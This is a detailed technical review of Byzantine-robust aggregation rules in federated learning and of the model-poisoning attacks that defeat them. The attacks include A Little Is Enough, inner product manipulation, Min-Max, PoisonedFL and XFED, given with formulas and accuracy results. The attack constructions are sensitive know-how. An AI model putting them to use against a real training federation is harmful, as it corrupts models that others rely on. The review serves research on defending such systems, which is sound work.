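The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum come from *Byzantine Machine Learning* and apply to the variant that scores each update by its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours. For Krum, the upper bound is (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), slightly better than the earlier 6 · (n − f)/(n − 2f), which gives 8. The lower bound is 1.29, up from the 1 that Allouah and colleagues had proved for Krum in this case.

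The same paper calls its Multi-Krum result the first proof that the rule is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed it. That is true for the variance criterion, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already bounded an adapted Multi-Krum in terms of the largest distance between honest updates. Converted to the variance criterion, that bound gives a κ of about 9.3 for this example and grows in proportion to n when f/n stays fixed, whereas the 2026 bound depends only on f/n.

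The bounds don't settle whether Krum or Multi-Krum is more robust in the worst case, because their ranges overlap here and for every other n and f. The upper bound for Multi-Krum is loose when attackers are rare. With f = 0, Multi-Krum is plain averaging and has no error, but the formula still gives an upper bound of 1.

For the median, the geometric median and Krum, the coefficient cannot be much below 1, even with a single attacker. Suppose ten honest clients send −1, ten send 1, and one Byzantine client also sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. All three rules output 1, so the ratio of squared error to honest variance is 1, while the universal lower bound for one attacker among 21 clients is 0.05. The trimmed mean's coefficient, by contrast, falls towards zero as f/n does. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which first averages each update with those closest to it, gives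 the other rules the same property.

### A small deviation in every coordinate

The size of the model matters even though none of the coefficients in the table contains d, because the variance in the definition of κ is a sum over all the coordinates.

If a model has a million parameters and honest updates have noise of 0.001 in each coordinate, the total noise in one update has length √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1. Two honest updates are then typically √2, or about 1.4, apart. With a coefficient of 7.1, the guarantee for the median allows a total error of √7.1, or about 2.7, which is 2,700 times the noise in any one coordinate.

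An attacker can use this allowance in two ways. The first is to put it all in a single coordinate. A Byzantine client sends the honest average with one coordinate shifted by 0.9. Its squared distance from each honest update is about 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, compared with about 2 between two honest updates. Krum therefore scores the malicious update as more central than the honest ones, although one of its parameters is off by 900 times the usual noise.

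The other way is to shift every coordinate by 0.001. Each shift looks like ordinary noise, but together they make a vector of length 1. In general, a deviation of size s in each of d coordinates has length s√d. The median and the trimmed mean would catch the shift of 0.9, but they work on each coordinate separately, so they can't detect that a million small shifts add up to a large deviation. Honest noise also grows with √d, but its direction changes each round, so it largely cancels over time, while attackers can push in the same direction every round.

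El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, argued from this leeway that a proof of convergence is not enough, because a model can converge to a useless state. They built a simple attack on it, which proved very effective on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their remedy was Bulyan, which has two steps:

1. Run Krum on all the updates, move the winner to a selected set, and repeat on the remaining updates until the set holds n − 2f − 2 of them.
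2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f − 2 values closest to it.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives these set sizes and the requirement that n be at least 4f + 3, which ensures that the second step has at least one value to average. According to *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the requirement also leaves enough clients for every run of Krum and ensures that honest clients form a majority of the selected set. With 20 clients, Bulyan can tolerate at most 4 attackers, and it then selects 10 updates and averages only 2 values in each coordinate. *FedGraM* (2025) describes a version that selects n − 2f updates and averages n − 4f values.

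El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan limits how far an attacker can move a single coordinate to the order of 1/√d. In the example, this is roughly 1/1,000 = 0.001, so the shift of 0.9 no longer works. In their experiments, Bulyan converged as if the server had used only honest gradients, with a reasonable increase in batch size. But shifts of 0.001 in a million coordinates still combine into a shift of length 1. Bulyan's second step treats coordinates separately, as the median does, so it does not rule out the spread-out attack.

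### Searching for the direction of greatest spread

To detect the spread-out attack, a rule has to check directions that combine coordinates. In the example, the attackers' updates are at distance 1 from the honest average along one such direction, while honest updates vary by only 0.001 along it.

Spectral filtering searches for such lines. It works because attackers can't move the average without also increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the updates sits at distance z from the honest average, all on the same side, the overall average moves by εz and the variance along that line rises by ε(1 − ε)z². With ε = 0.2, moving the average by δ adds 4δ² to the variance, so a server that keeps the variance low in every direction also keeps the shift small.

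The server computes the covariance matrix of the updates and its dominant eigenvector, the direction in which they vary most. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server accepts the current weighted average. Otherwise it projects each update onto the direction, lowers the weight of those that lie far from the centre, and starts again. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) cites thresholds of √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times the honest variance. With a tighter threshold, the server would start discarding honest clients.

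This procedure limits the error to the order of √ε times the standard deviation of the honest inputs in the direction where they vary most, with no factor of √d. Choudhary and colleagues call rules with such a bound "strong". They call the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median "weak", because their error bounds, relative to the same standard deviation, grow with √(εd). This doesn't contradict the dimension-free κ of Allouah and colleagues, whose bound uses the sum of the variances over all coordinates instead of the largest variance in a single direction.

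Divide-and-conquer (DnC), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, applies the same idea with less computation. The server picks a random subset of the coordinates, finds the direction in which the updates vary most on that subset, and marks the updates with the largest projections onto it as suspect. It repeats this with new subsets and averages only the updates it never marked. The number marked each time is a multiple of f, so the server needs an estimate of f.

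How much a spectral method gains depends on the number of clients as well as on d. The guarantee depends on the spread of the honest updates the server received, and 16 honest updates can differ in at most 15 independent directions. Their variance in the widest direction is therefore at least a fifteenth of the total, however many parameters the model has. Ignoring constants, this means the strong bound can be smaller than the weak one by a factor of at most √15, about 3.9, rather than √d. In the example, each honest update lies about 1 from the average in its own direction, so four attackers at distance 1 stand out much less than the 0.001 figure suggests. The case for spectral methods is strongest when a round has thousands of updates.

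### The filters as people run them

The strong guarantee assumes the server can find the direction of greatest spread, and exact methods take about d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for d = 10,000. With cubic scaling, a single search would take about 47 days for a small image model with 300,000 parameters. Implementations therefore cut each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 coordinates, filter each chunk separately and join the results.

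The HIDRA attack exploits the chunks. The attacker is assumed to know the rule and its threshold. Within each chunk, the attacker computes the honest average and places all the Byzantine updates at one point on the opposite side of that average, as far out as the variance threshold allows. The variance stays within the threshold, so the filter removes nothing. The aggregate moves towards zero, and the model learns little from the round.

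In a single chunk the damage is of the order of √ε, which matches the theoretical limit and shows that it is tight. But the attacker can do this much damage in every chunk. A million parameters make 1,000 chunks, and 1,000 equal shifts at right angles to one another combine into a shift √1,000, or about 32, times as long as each one. The total error is again of the order of √(εd), so chunking loses the advantage that strong rules have over weak ones.

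With 20% of the updates corrupted, HIDRA cut accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several experiments. Earlier attacks in the same setting lowered accuracy by less than 5%. A weaker version of HIDRA doesn't need to see every honest update, because it estimates the honest average from the attacker's own clients.

Choudhary and colleagues also proved that, for certain sets of vectors, a fast strong rule would yield a fast way to find the direction of greatest spread, and concluded that the bottleneck is hard to avoid in general. The bottleneck matters less when there are few clients. They note that approximate methods take about n²d operations, roughly as many as Krum, and with 20 clients a server could handle that without chunks.

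Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) offered a reply for larger n in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. (Kolluri and Saxena worked on both papers.) Their rule, RandEigen, filters whole updates in time roughly proportional to nd. It finds the dominant direction with a fast randomised method and replaces the fixed threshold with a check on whether the filtering has converged, so the server needs no advance estimate of the honest variance. It ran about 15 times faster than the earlier filter at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times faster above d = 8,000. Lee and colleagues report that it mitigated HIDRA and every other attack they tried, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when nobody attacked. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) has since used RandEigen as its strong aggregation rule.

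RandEigen's proof covers a smaller share of attackers than the bounds on κ do. It assumes that fewer than one update in twelve is corrupt, which allows only one Byzantine client among 20, although the rule still worked in experiments with 20% corrupted. HIDRA is also a favourable test for RandEigen because it targets a fixed threshold, which RandEigen doesn't have. Lee and colleagues add that an attack might succeed while biasing each step only slightly, which a bound on the error in each round would not prevent.

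## How do poisoned updates get past robust rules?

A robust aggregation rule has to tolerate differences as large as those between honest clients' updates, or it would discard some of those updates. Attackers can therefore choose one harmful direction and shift their updates along it by no more than honest updates already vary. These shifts add up because the Byzantine clients all use the same direction, while the noise in honest updates points in many directions and largely cancels.

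### The seven clients again

The five honest clients still send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, but the two Byzantine clients now send 0.7 each instead of −10, copying an honest client as the mimic attack does. The last column of the table subtracts 0.9 from every value to imitate a late stage of training, when the true gradient has shrunk but the sampling noise has not.

| Rule | Two clients send −10 | Two clients send 0.7 | The same, late in training |
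|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average, for comparison | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Plain mean | −2.13 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Norm bounding, M = 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 5 updates | 1.02 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The plain mean now does best, tied with norm bounding, because the attackers have only two sevenths of the weight and their value is only 0.32 below the honest average. Krum does worst because it selects 0.7. Each 0.7 has two identical neighbours and a third at 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.04, while 0.9, which Krum selected before, still scores 0.09. Multi-Krum keeps both Byzantine updates and discards the honest 1.1 and 1.4.

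The median and the trimmed mean give the same results as before because any two values at or below 0.7 have the same effect on them. The −10s were therefore already the worst possible attack on these rules in a single round. Against norm bounding, the subtle attack is much weaker than the crude one, so an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule has to compromise between the two.

In the middle column, every rule still moves the model in the right direction. In the last column, the attackers use the same method, but Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean move the model in the wrong direction, and the median doesn't move it at all. The damage depends on the size of the noise in the honest updates relative to the length of the gradient.

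### A Little Is Enough

Many of these attacks follow one formula. All Byzantine clients send

ḡ + ζ · a

where ḡ is an estimate of the honest average, a is a harmful direction and ζ sets how far to go. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses this form for the two attacks from 2019 that researchers still use as standard tests.

The first, A Little Is Enough, came from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019). It shifts every coordinate by the same number of standard deviations:

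vₖ = μₖ − z · σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in coordinate k. The attackers choose z so that their value ends up in the middle of the sorted list. For this they need some honest clients to lie even further out than they do. With n clients, f of them Byzantine, they need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest clients beyond them, and if honest values follow a normal distribution, the largest shift that achieves this satisfies

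Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 50 and f = 12, s is 14. The attackers need 14 of the 38 honest clients beyond them, so Φ(z) = 24/38 and z is about 0.34. The preprint divided by all n clients instead of the honest ones, which would give 0.58. One of the referees' reports on the conference version writes out the fraction used here.

The attackers do not need to see other clients' updates, because they can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the honest gradients their own clients would have sent. This works best when all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is also where robust rules were thought to be safest.

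Krum is vulnerable because, in high dimensions, an update near the honest average is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. The update keeps this advantage when it is shifted from the average by less than one standard deviation in every coordinate, and identical copies from the other attackers give it neighbours at distance zero.

*A Little Is Enough* first measured the harm from such shifts with no defence and every client shifting its parameters. A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a shift of one standard deviation cut it to 20.9%. On the easier MNIST digits, the same shifts cut accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%.

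In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of the 51 clients were Byzantine and shifted their updates by one standard deviation. Compared with training without an attack, Krum lost 66% of its accuracy, Bulyan 52% and a version of the trimmed mean 45%. Plain averaging lost only 28% because the honest majority diluted the shift. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of clients were Byzantine. An attacker who suspects that the server uses plain averaging can have one client send a huge vector while the others carry out the subtle attack.

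With 12 of 51 clients Byzantine, the formula limits z to about 0.36, but these experiments used 1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST. The attack evidently can do harm without capturing the median exactly. One referee complained that the evaluation did not specify whether the attackers had seen the honest updates, which matters because a claimed advantage of the attack is that they don't need to. The published abstract reports that corrupting fewer than 25% of clients could cut accuracy by 50% on three image datasets, and that attackers can use the same leeway to insert backdoors.

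### Reversing the step

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, took the honest average itself as the guide. Gradient descent makes progress only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, so the attackers try to make it negative. In inner product manipulation, each Byzantine client sends

v = −ε · v̄

where v̄ is the average of the honest updates. The attackers must know or estimate v̄, and the right ε depends on the rule.

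Against the median, ε should be large. If n = 2f + 1 and all f attackers place their value below every honest one, the median is the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that this reverses the expected step whenever every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is about 0.29σ, and the gradient's coordinates eventually fall below it if training converges.

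Against Krum, ε should be small. When the gradient is short, −εv̄ then lies close to the centre of the honest updates, and a group of identical attackers gets the best score. The paper's theorem for this case is not very practical, because it requires more than 884 honest clients for ε = 0.1. But its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and the attack worked in experiments with 14.

Those experiments trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and started the attack after some normal training. Against 12 Byzantine clients, the median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10, and stopped making progress even when the attackers sent zeros. Against 11, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10.

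This explains why the rules had done so well in earlier tests. Krum's "omniscient" attackers had in effect used a very large ε. The label-flipping clients used to test the median probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects partly cancelled. But Byzantine fractions of 44% and 48% are close to the theoretical maximum, so these results are weak evidence of what 5% or 10% could do.

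### Solving for the most harmful update

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the attack into an optimisation problem. Let s be a vector of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would rise or fall in an honest round, w the model the server would compute without the attack, and w′ the model it computes with it. The attackers look for updates that maximise

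sᵀ(w − w′)

so that each parameter moves as far as possible against its honest direction. The solution depends on the aggregation rule.

- **Krum.** One attacker sends the model it received minus λs, and the others send near-copies to support it. The attackers start from an upper bound on λ and halve it until a simulated Krum selects their update.
- **Median and trimmed mean.** In each coordinate, the attackers send values just beyond the lowest or highest honest one, on the side that opposes s. For the trimmed mean, this is the best possible attack in a single round.

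Attackers with full knowledge see every honest model, while those with partial knowledge see only the honest models on the clients they control. In the second case, they estimate the mean and standard deviation from those models and send values three to four standard deviations from the mean. The main tests had 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, with moderately heterogeneous data. The table lists error rates for neural networks.

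| Dataset and rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue images, Krum | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue images, trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue images, median | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Random Gaussian updates with the same mean and variance as honest ones did almost no damage on MNIST, so resembling honest updates is not enough; the poisoned updates also need to push the model in a consistent harmful direction. Attacks that did this became effective once 10 to 15% of clients were compromised. An operator would have had trouble noticing them, because the training error kept falling until the model converged, as it would in a healthy run.

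Plain averaging was also vulnerable to this attack. In a smaller test with logistic regression on 6,000 MNIST images, the partial-knowledge attack raised the error of plain averaging from 10% to 54%, that of the trimmed mean from 12% to 27%, and that of the median from 13% to 19%.

The attackers also had to guess the rule correctly. Updates crafted against the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 14%, and updates crafted against Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%.

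Min-Max and Min-Sum, published in 2021, removed the need to know the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reasoned that any robust rule must accept an update that lies within the cluster of honest ones. The attackers start from the honest average, choose a harmful direction p, such as the reverse of that average, and send

v = v̄ + γ · p

with the largest γ that keeps v inside the cluster. In Min-Max, v may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

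maxᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖

In Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances from v to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update:

Σᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The most distant honest values in the seven-client example are 0.7 and 1.4, so Min-Max allows the attackers to send a value as low as 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, which is the value they sent. In high dimension, with independent noise, Min-Max allows a shift of about one standard deviation in every coordinate, regardless of the number of attackers. That is about three times the 0.34 standard deviations that A Little Is Enough permits for 12 attackers among 50 clients.

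The larger allowance let Min-Max and Min-Sum do more damage. On CIFAR-10, with no access to honest clients' updates, they reduced accuracy by up to 44.5 percentage points, compared with 30.0 for A Little Is Enough and 11.8 for the attack by Fang and colleagues. Versions tailored to a known rule did only slightly more damage, at 45.6 points, so hiding the rule from attackers helps the server very little. Mouri and colleagues note that attacks of this kind typically need to control about 20% of clients.

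DnC, the spectral filter that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in the same paper, was the defence that withstood the attacks. It reduced the worst accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 from 36.8 percentage points to 6.1, and that remaining loss came from an attack they had designed specifically against DnC. On heterogeneous handwriting data, DnC clearly outperformed earlier rules only when the attackers couldn't see honest updates.

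### One direction in every round

The attacks described so far choose their malicious updates anew in each round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that the attacks lose much of their effect as a result. In a test on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the researchers tracked how often each coordinate of a malicious update changed sign between rounds. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of the signs flipped per round during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, successive malicious updates cancelled each other out, and the model recovered.

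If an attacker's 1,000 pushes of size 1 all have the same sign, they add up to 1,000 in magnitude. If the sign has a 10% chance of flipping each round, the total is typically about 95, and with a 40% chance it is about 39.

PoisonedFL, the attack they built on this observation and presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, draws a random vector s of +1s and −1s once and keeps it for the whole of training. In round t, each malicious client sends

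vₜ = kₜ ⊙ s

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and kₜ is a vector of positive sizes. The direction is random because a large enough move in almost any direction ruins a neural network. To set the sizes, the attackers estimate what honest updates look like from the sequence of models the server has sent out. They also run a statistical test on whether the model has been moving along s. If not, the server must be filtering them out, and they reduce the size.

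The attackers don't know the aggregation rule or any honest client's data or updates. They can emulate many phones on one laptop instead of hacking real ones. The MNIST test used one fake client for every five genuine ones.

In the paper's experiments, PoisonedFL broke all eight existing defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. The eight include Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, norm bounding and FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset. A new defence that looked for clients whose updates had suspiciously constant signs also failed, because the attackers could flip a few signs at random in each round without weakening the attack much.

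### No contact between attackers

XFED, published by Mouri and colleagues in April 2026, drops coordination altogether. Each compromised client computes its honest update φ, picks a unit vector ψ pointing the opposite way, and sends

φ + μψ

The only difficulty is choosing μ without seeing other clients. XFED uses the steps that the shared model has taken in past rounds as a guide to how far apart honest clients are. For each coordinate it takes the median of those steps and their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds cannot distort, and sets

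μ = ‖median + λ · deviation‖

with λ = 4 in the main tests. No attacker sends anything to another, but their updates still line up, presumably because honest updates on similar data point in similar directions and so do their opposites. Nearly all the datasets in the main tests were IID, which helps.

Mouri and colleagues also reran PoisonedFL, so the two attacks can be compared under the same conditions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost when 20% of clients are malicious. FLAME, one of the newer defences, groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise.

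| Aggregation | PoisonedFL, MNIST | XFED, MNIST | PoisonedFL, CIFAR-10 | XFED, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.6 | 81.4 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 8.3 | 12.2 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 14.0 | 15.2 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.7 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 3.6 | 79.2 | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.2 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

FLTrust withstood XFED on every dataset, losing less than 9 points. Multi-Krum lost 10 to 22 points, so the paper counts it among the defences that XFED bypasses, but still recommends it for servers that have no trusted data and expect fewer than 20% of clients to be malicious. On MNIST, XFED broke FLAME and four other recent defences with just 5% of clients malicious.

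PoisonedFL looks much weaker here than in its own paper, particularly against Multi-Krum and FLTrust. This may be partly because the attack needs many rounds to accumulate its effect. The CIFAR-10 test by Mouri and colleagues ran for 255 rounds, while PoisonedFL's MNIST demonstration ran for well over 2,000.

### Finding the edge of what a defence accepts

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) classifies defences by how they treat suspicious updates. A hard boundary, as in Multi-Krum, excludes every update outside it, while soft and semi-soft boundaries reduce an update's weight. The paper's attack, BAPerturb, uses a different method for each type of boundary, so attackers have to know or guess which type they face.

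For a hard boundary, the attackers use the server's previous step as the centre of the honest updates. They look for a gradient that is close enough in direction to pass the filter but at least a set distance from the centre, then flip the signs of some of its coordinates. For soft boundaries, they model an update's weight as an S-shaped curve and pick a gradient that falls at a chosen point on the curve.

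The tests simulated a cross-device federation of 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The server selected 10% of clients per round. The table gives the final test error, including mistakes the model would have made without an attack. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error of 90%.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
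| Median | 38.2% | 23.9% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.9% | 49.8% | 90.0% |
| Geometric median | 88.3% | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Bulyan | 72.2% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| DnC | 49.3% | 43.2% | 84.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 13.5% | 12.6% | 45.6% |
| SignGuard | 7.9% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| RoseAgg | 1.9% | 12.2% | 19.9% |
| FLAME | 1.7% | 10.6% | 17.9% |

Only FLAME and RoseAgg, which gives less weight to clients that appear to collude, remained robust on all three datasets. DnC, the strongest defence of 2021, failed on at least one. It's hard to judge how alarming these numbers are, because the paper says only that attackers make up less than half of the clients.

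Most of the older attacks had little effect in this setting, at least on MNIST. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the lower chance that the server selects a malicious client. That can't be the whole explanation, because random selection doesn't change the attackers' average share of the clients in each round.

How well FLAME holds up depends on the attack. It kept its error on MNIST below 2% against BAPerturb but lost 79 points of accuracy to XFED. Even in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, an older attack called FedPerturb, which alters only a few well-chosen parameters, raised FLAME's error on CIFAR-10 to 77%. A real attacker can try several attacks, and *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that attackers may well change tactics when their current ones fail.

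### What it means to break a robust rule

An attack can succeed against a provably robust rule either because the proof's assumptions do not hold or because an error within the proof's bound is still large enough to ruin the model. Papers that introduce these attacks often describe the rules as broken, but neither case makes a correct proof false.

Inner product manipulation works against Krum because Krum's assumptions fail. Krum's original guarantee requires the noise in an honest update to stay below 1/η of the gradient's length. With 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, η is about 59, and few training runs could meet that condition for long. Xie and colleagues write that their attacks work even when the earlier papers' assumptions hold, but this is impossible for Krum, because their theorem has the average step going uphill, which Krum's assumptions rule out.

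The same attack works against the median by exploiting the distance that the earlier theorem allows between the median and the true gradient. When the gradient is shorter than the maximum distance allowed, the median can point the opposite way without violating the theorem. Xie and colleagues say they do not dispute such guarantees, but they reject the idea that a bounded distance is enough.

A Little Is Enough argues that defences fail outside their working hypotheses. A referee asked whether this was a tautology, which it would be if every theorem required low noise. But guarantees based on the robustness coefficient κ make no assumption about noise, so they still hold when the variance among honest updates is large, though they then permit a large error.

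That permitted error can do serious damage even under the best possible rule. With 12 Byzantine clients among 51, no rule can have a κ below 12/27, or about 0.44. In the worst case, its output can therefore be off by √0.44, or about 0.67, times the total spread of the honest updates. A shift of 0.67 standard deviations in every coordinate would be an error of the same size. A Little Is Enough reports that a shift of 0.5 standard deviations halved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Normally distributed honest updates are not the worst case, so a good rule may do better on them, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

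Fang and colleagues argue that the published error rates for the median and trimmed mean still hold under their attack, because such rates ignore constant factors. For example, errors of 1/√m and 100/√m count as the same rate. They are right about constants, but the proofs behind those rates also assume IID data and, for the optimal rates, a strongly convex loss. The main tests of the attack all used heterogeneous data, and most used neural networks, so at least part of the damage occurred where the theorems don't apply.

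The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers any behaviour by the Byzantine clients over any number of rounds, including attacks that keep pushing in one direction. But it guarantees only a small gradient, not an accurate model. Xie, Fang and Gong make a similar point about why proofs don't stop PoisonedFL. They say that the assumptions often fail, and that a bounded change in the parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in the error rate.

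Some defences guarantee accuracy directly. FLCert trains several models on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote, which guarantees a minimum accuracy under any attack. According to Xie, Fang and Gong, that minimum falls to zero once a moderate number of clients are malicious.

Another referee of A Little Is Enough pointed to DRACO, a defence in which several clients compute the same gradients. The server compares their answers to recover the correct result exactly, so the defence does not depend on the spread of honest updates. This suits a data centre, where the operator can give several machines the same data and pay for the extra computation, but clients in a federation do not share their data.

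## Does remembering earlier rounds help?

Memory helps when the same clients return round after round, because it exposes attacks that work by repetition. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) examined one such attack, A Little Is Enough. The shifts it applied in successive rounds pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (identical directions would give 1). When the attackers reversed the sign of the shift every other round, the model trained normally under the trimmed mean.

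### A limit on rules without memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a server that ignores which worker sent each update cannot always reach the optimum, however long it trains. The theorem covers every permutation-invariant algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same when the updates within each round are reordered. Krum, Bulyan, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are all permutation-invariant. So is a server that averages its own past steps, because it stores the aggregates but not who sent each update.

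Let δ be the Byzantine share of the clients, σ² the variance of an honest gradient and μ the least curvature of the loss. If δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), there is a training problem with IID data on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ

The number of rounds does not appear in this expression, so more training does not lower the limit.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose 200 clients train a model with a single parameter x. In the all-honest situation, each client's gradient is x − 5 with probability 4% and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best model is x = 0.2. In the attacked situation, every honest gradient is x, so the best model is x = 0. But 48 of the clients are Byzantine, and about eight of them send x − 5 in each round.

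Whether or not there is an attack, the server receives about 192 copies of x and 8 of x − 5 per round. Any model it chooses will be at least 0.1 away from the optimum in one of the two situations. The server could tell them apart if it knew which client sent each value. Over 100 rounds without an attack, every client sends x − 5 about four times. With an attack, 152 clients never send it, and the other 48 send it about 17 times each.

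The condition on δn narrows the theorem. For 1,000 rounds it requires at least 32 Byzantine clients, and with 5 Byzantine clients it covers only one round. If attackers could control different clients in each round, the limit would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to prevent this.

### Client momentum

The simplest form of memory is a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients. In round t the client computes a new gradient gₜ and sends

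mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. The server can go on using a memoryless rule, because each client's average already links its rounds together.

The newest gradient has weight 1 − β, the one before it β(1 − β), and so on. If the noise in each gradient is independent with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

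(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · σ²

With β = 0.9 the factor is 0.1/1.9, so the variance becomes 19 times smaller and the standard deviation about 4.4 times smaller. With β = 0.99 the variance becomes 199 times smaller. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) has the same factor in its bound on the spread of honest momenta. The bound also has a term for differences between clients' data. Momentum does not reduce this term because those differences persist from round to round.

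With β = 0.9, an attacker who stays within one standard deviation of the honest updates can now deviate less than a quarter as far. In the 200-client example with β = 0.99, the median gives the right answer in both versions of the problem. When everyone is honest, the momenta cluster around x − 0.2, so their median is also close to x − 0.2. Under attack, 152 clients send x, so the median is x.

Raising β brings honest clients' momenta closer together but takes their average further from the current gradient, because momentum includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* analyses this trade-off and, in its proof, sets β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the step size and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Smaller steps therefore allow a larger β.

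With β chosen suitably, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

if the data are IID and the aggregation rule is good enough. This bound goes to zero as T grows. Adding clients shrinks the 1/n term but not δ, so a large federation still pays for its share of attackers with slower training.

### Centred clipping

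Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new rule to go with momentum. Centred clipping is norm bounding around a guess v at the honest average. The server works in four steps:

1. Take the previous round's aggregate as v.
2. Compute the difference mᵢ − v for each client.
3. Shorten any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ.
4. Add the average of these differences to v.

As a formula,

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

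For the seven clients with two sending −10, a guess of v = 1 and a radius of 0.5 give 0.87, compared with an honest average of 1.02. Norm bounding gave at most 0.37. The result depends heavily on the guess, since starting from v = 0 with the same radius gives only 0.21. The server can repeat the last three steps from the new v, but the default is one pass, which takes little more computation than averaging.

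Centred clipping stores only the last aggregate, so it also needs client momentum to escape the limit on memoryless rules. Its guarantee is also weak. The proof covers at most 10% Byzantine clients, and its error bound has a constant of 4,000, which at 10% permits an error about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to tighten the bound.

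Their main experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and batches of 32 images. They compared five rules under four attacks, with β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. In slides for their conference talk, Karimireddy and colleagues report that A Little Is Enough cost every rule 20 to 60% in accuracy without momentum, and that centred clipping with β = 0.99 matched training without an attack. (The slides label the dataset MNIST, while the paper's figure says CIFAR-10.)

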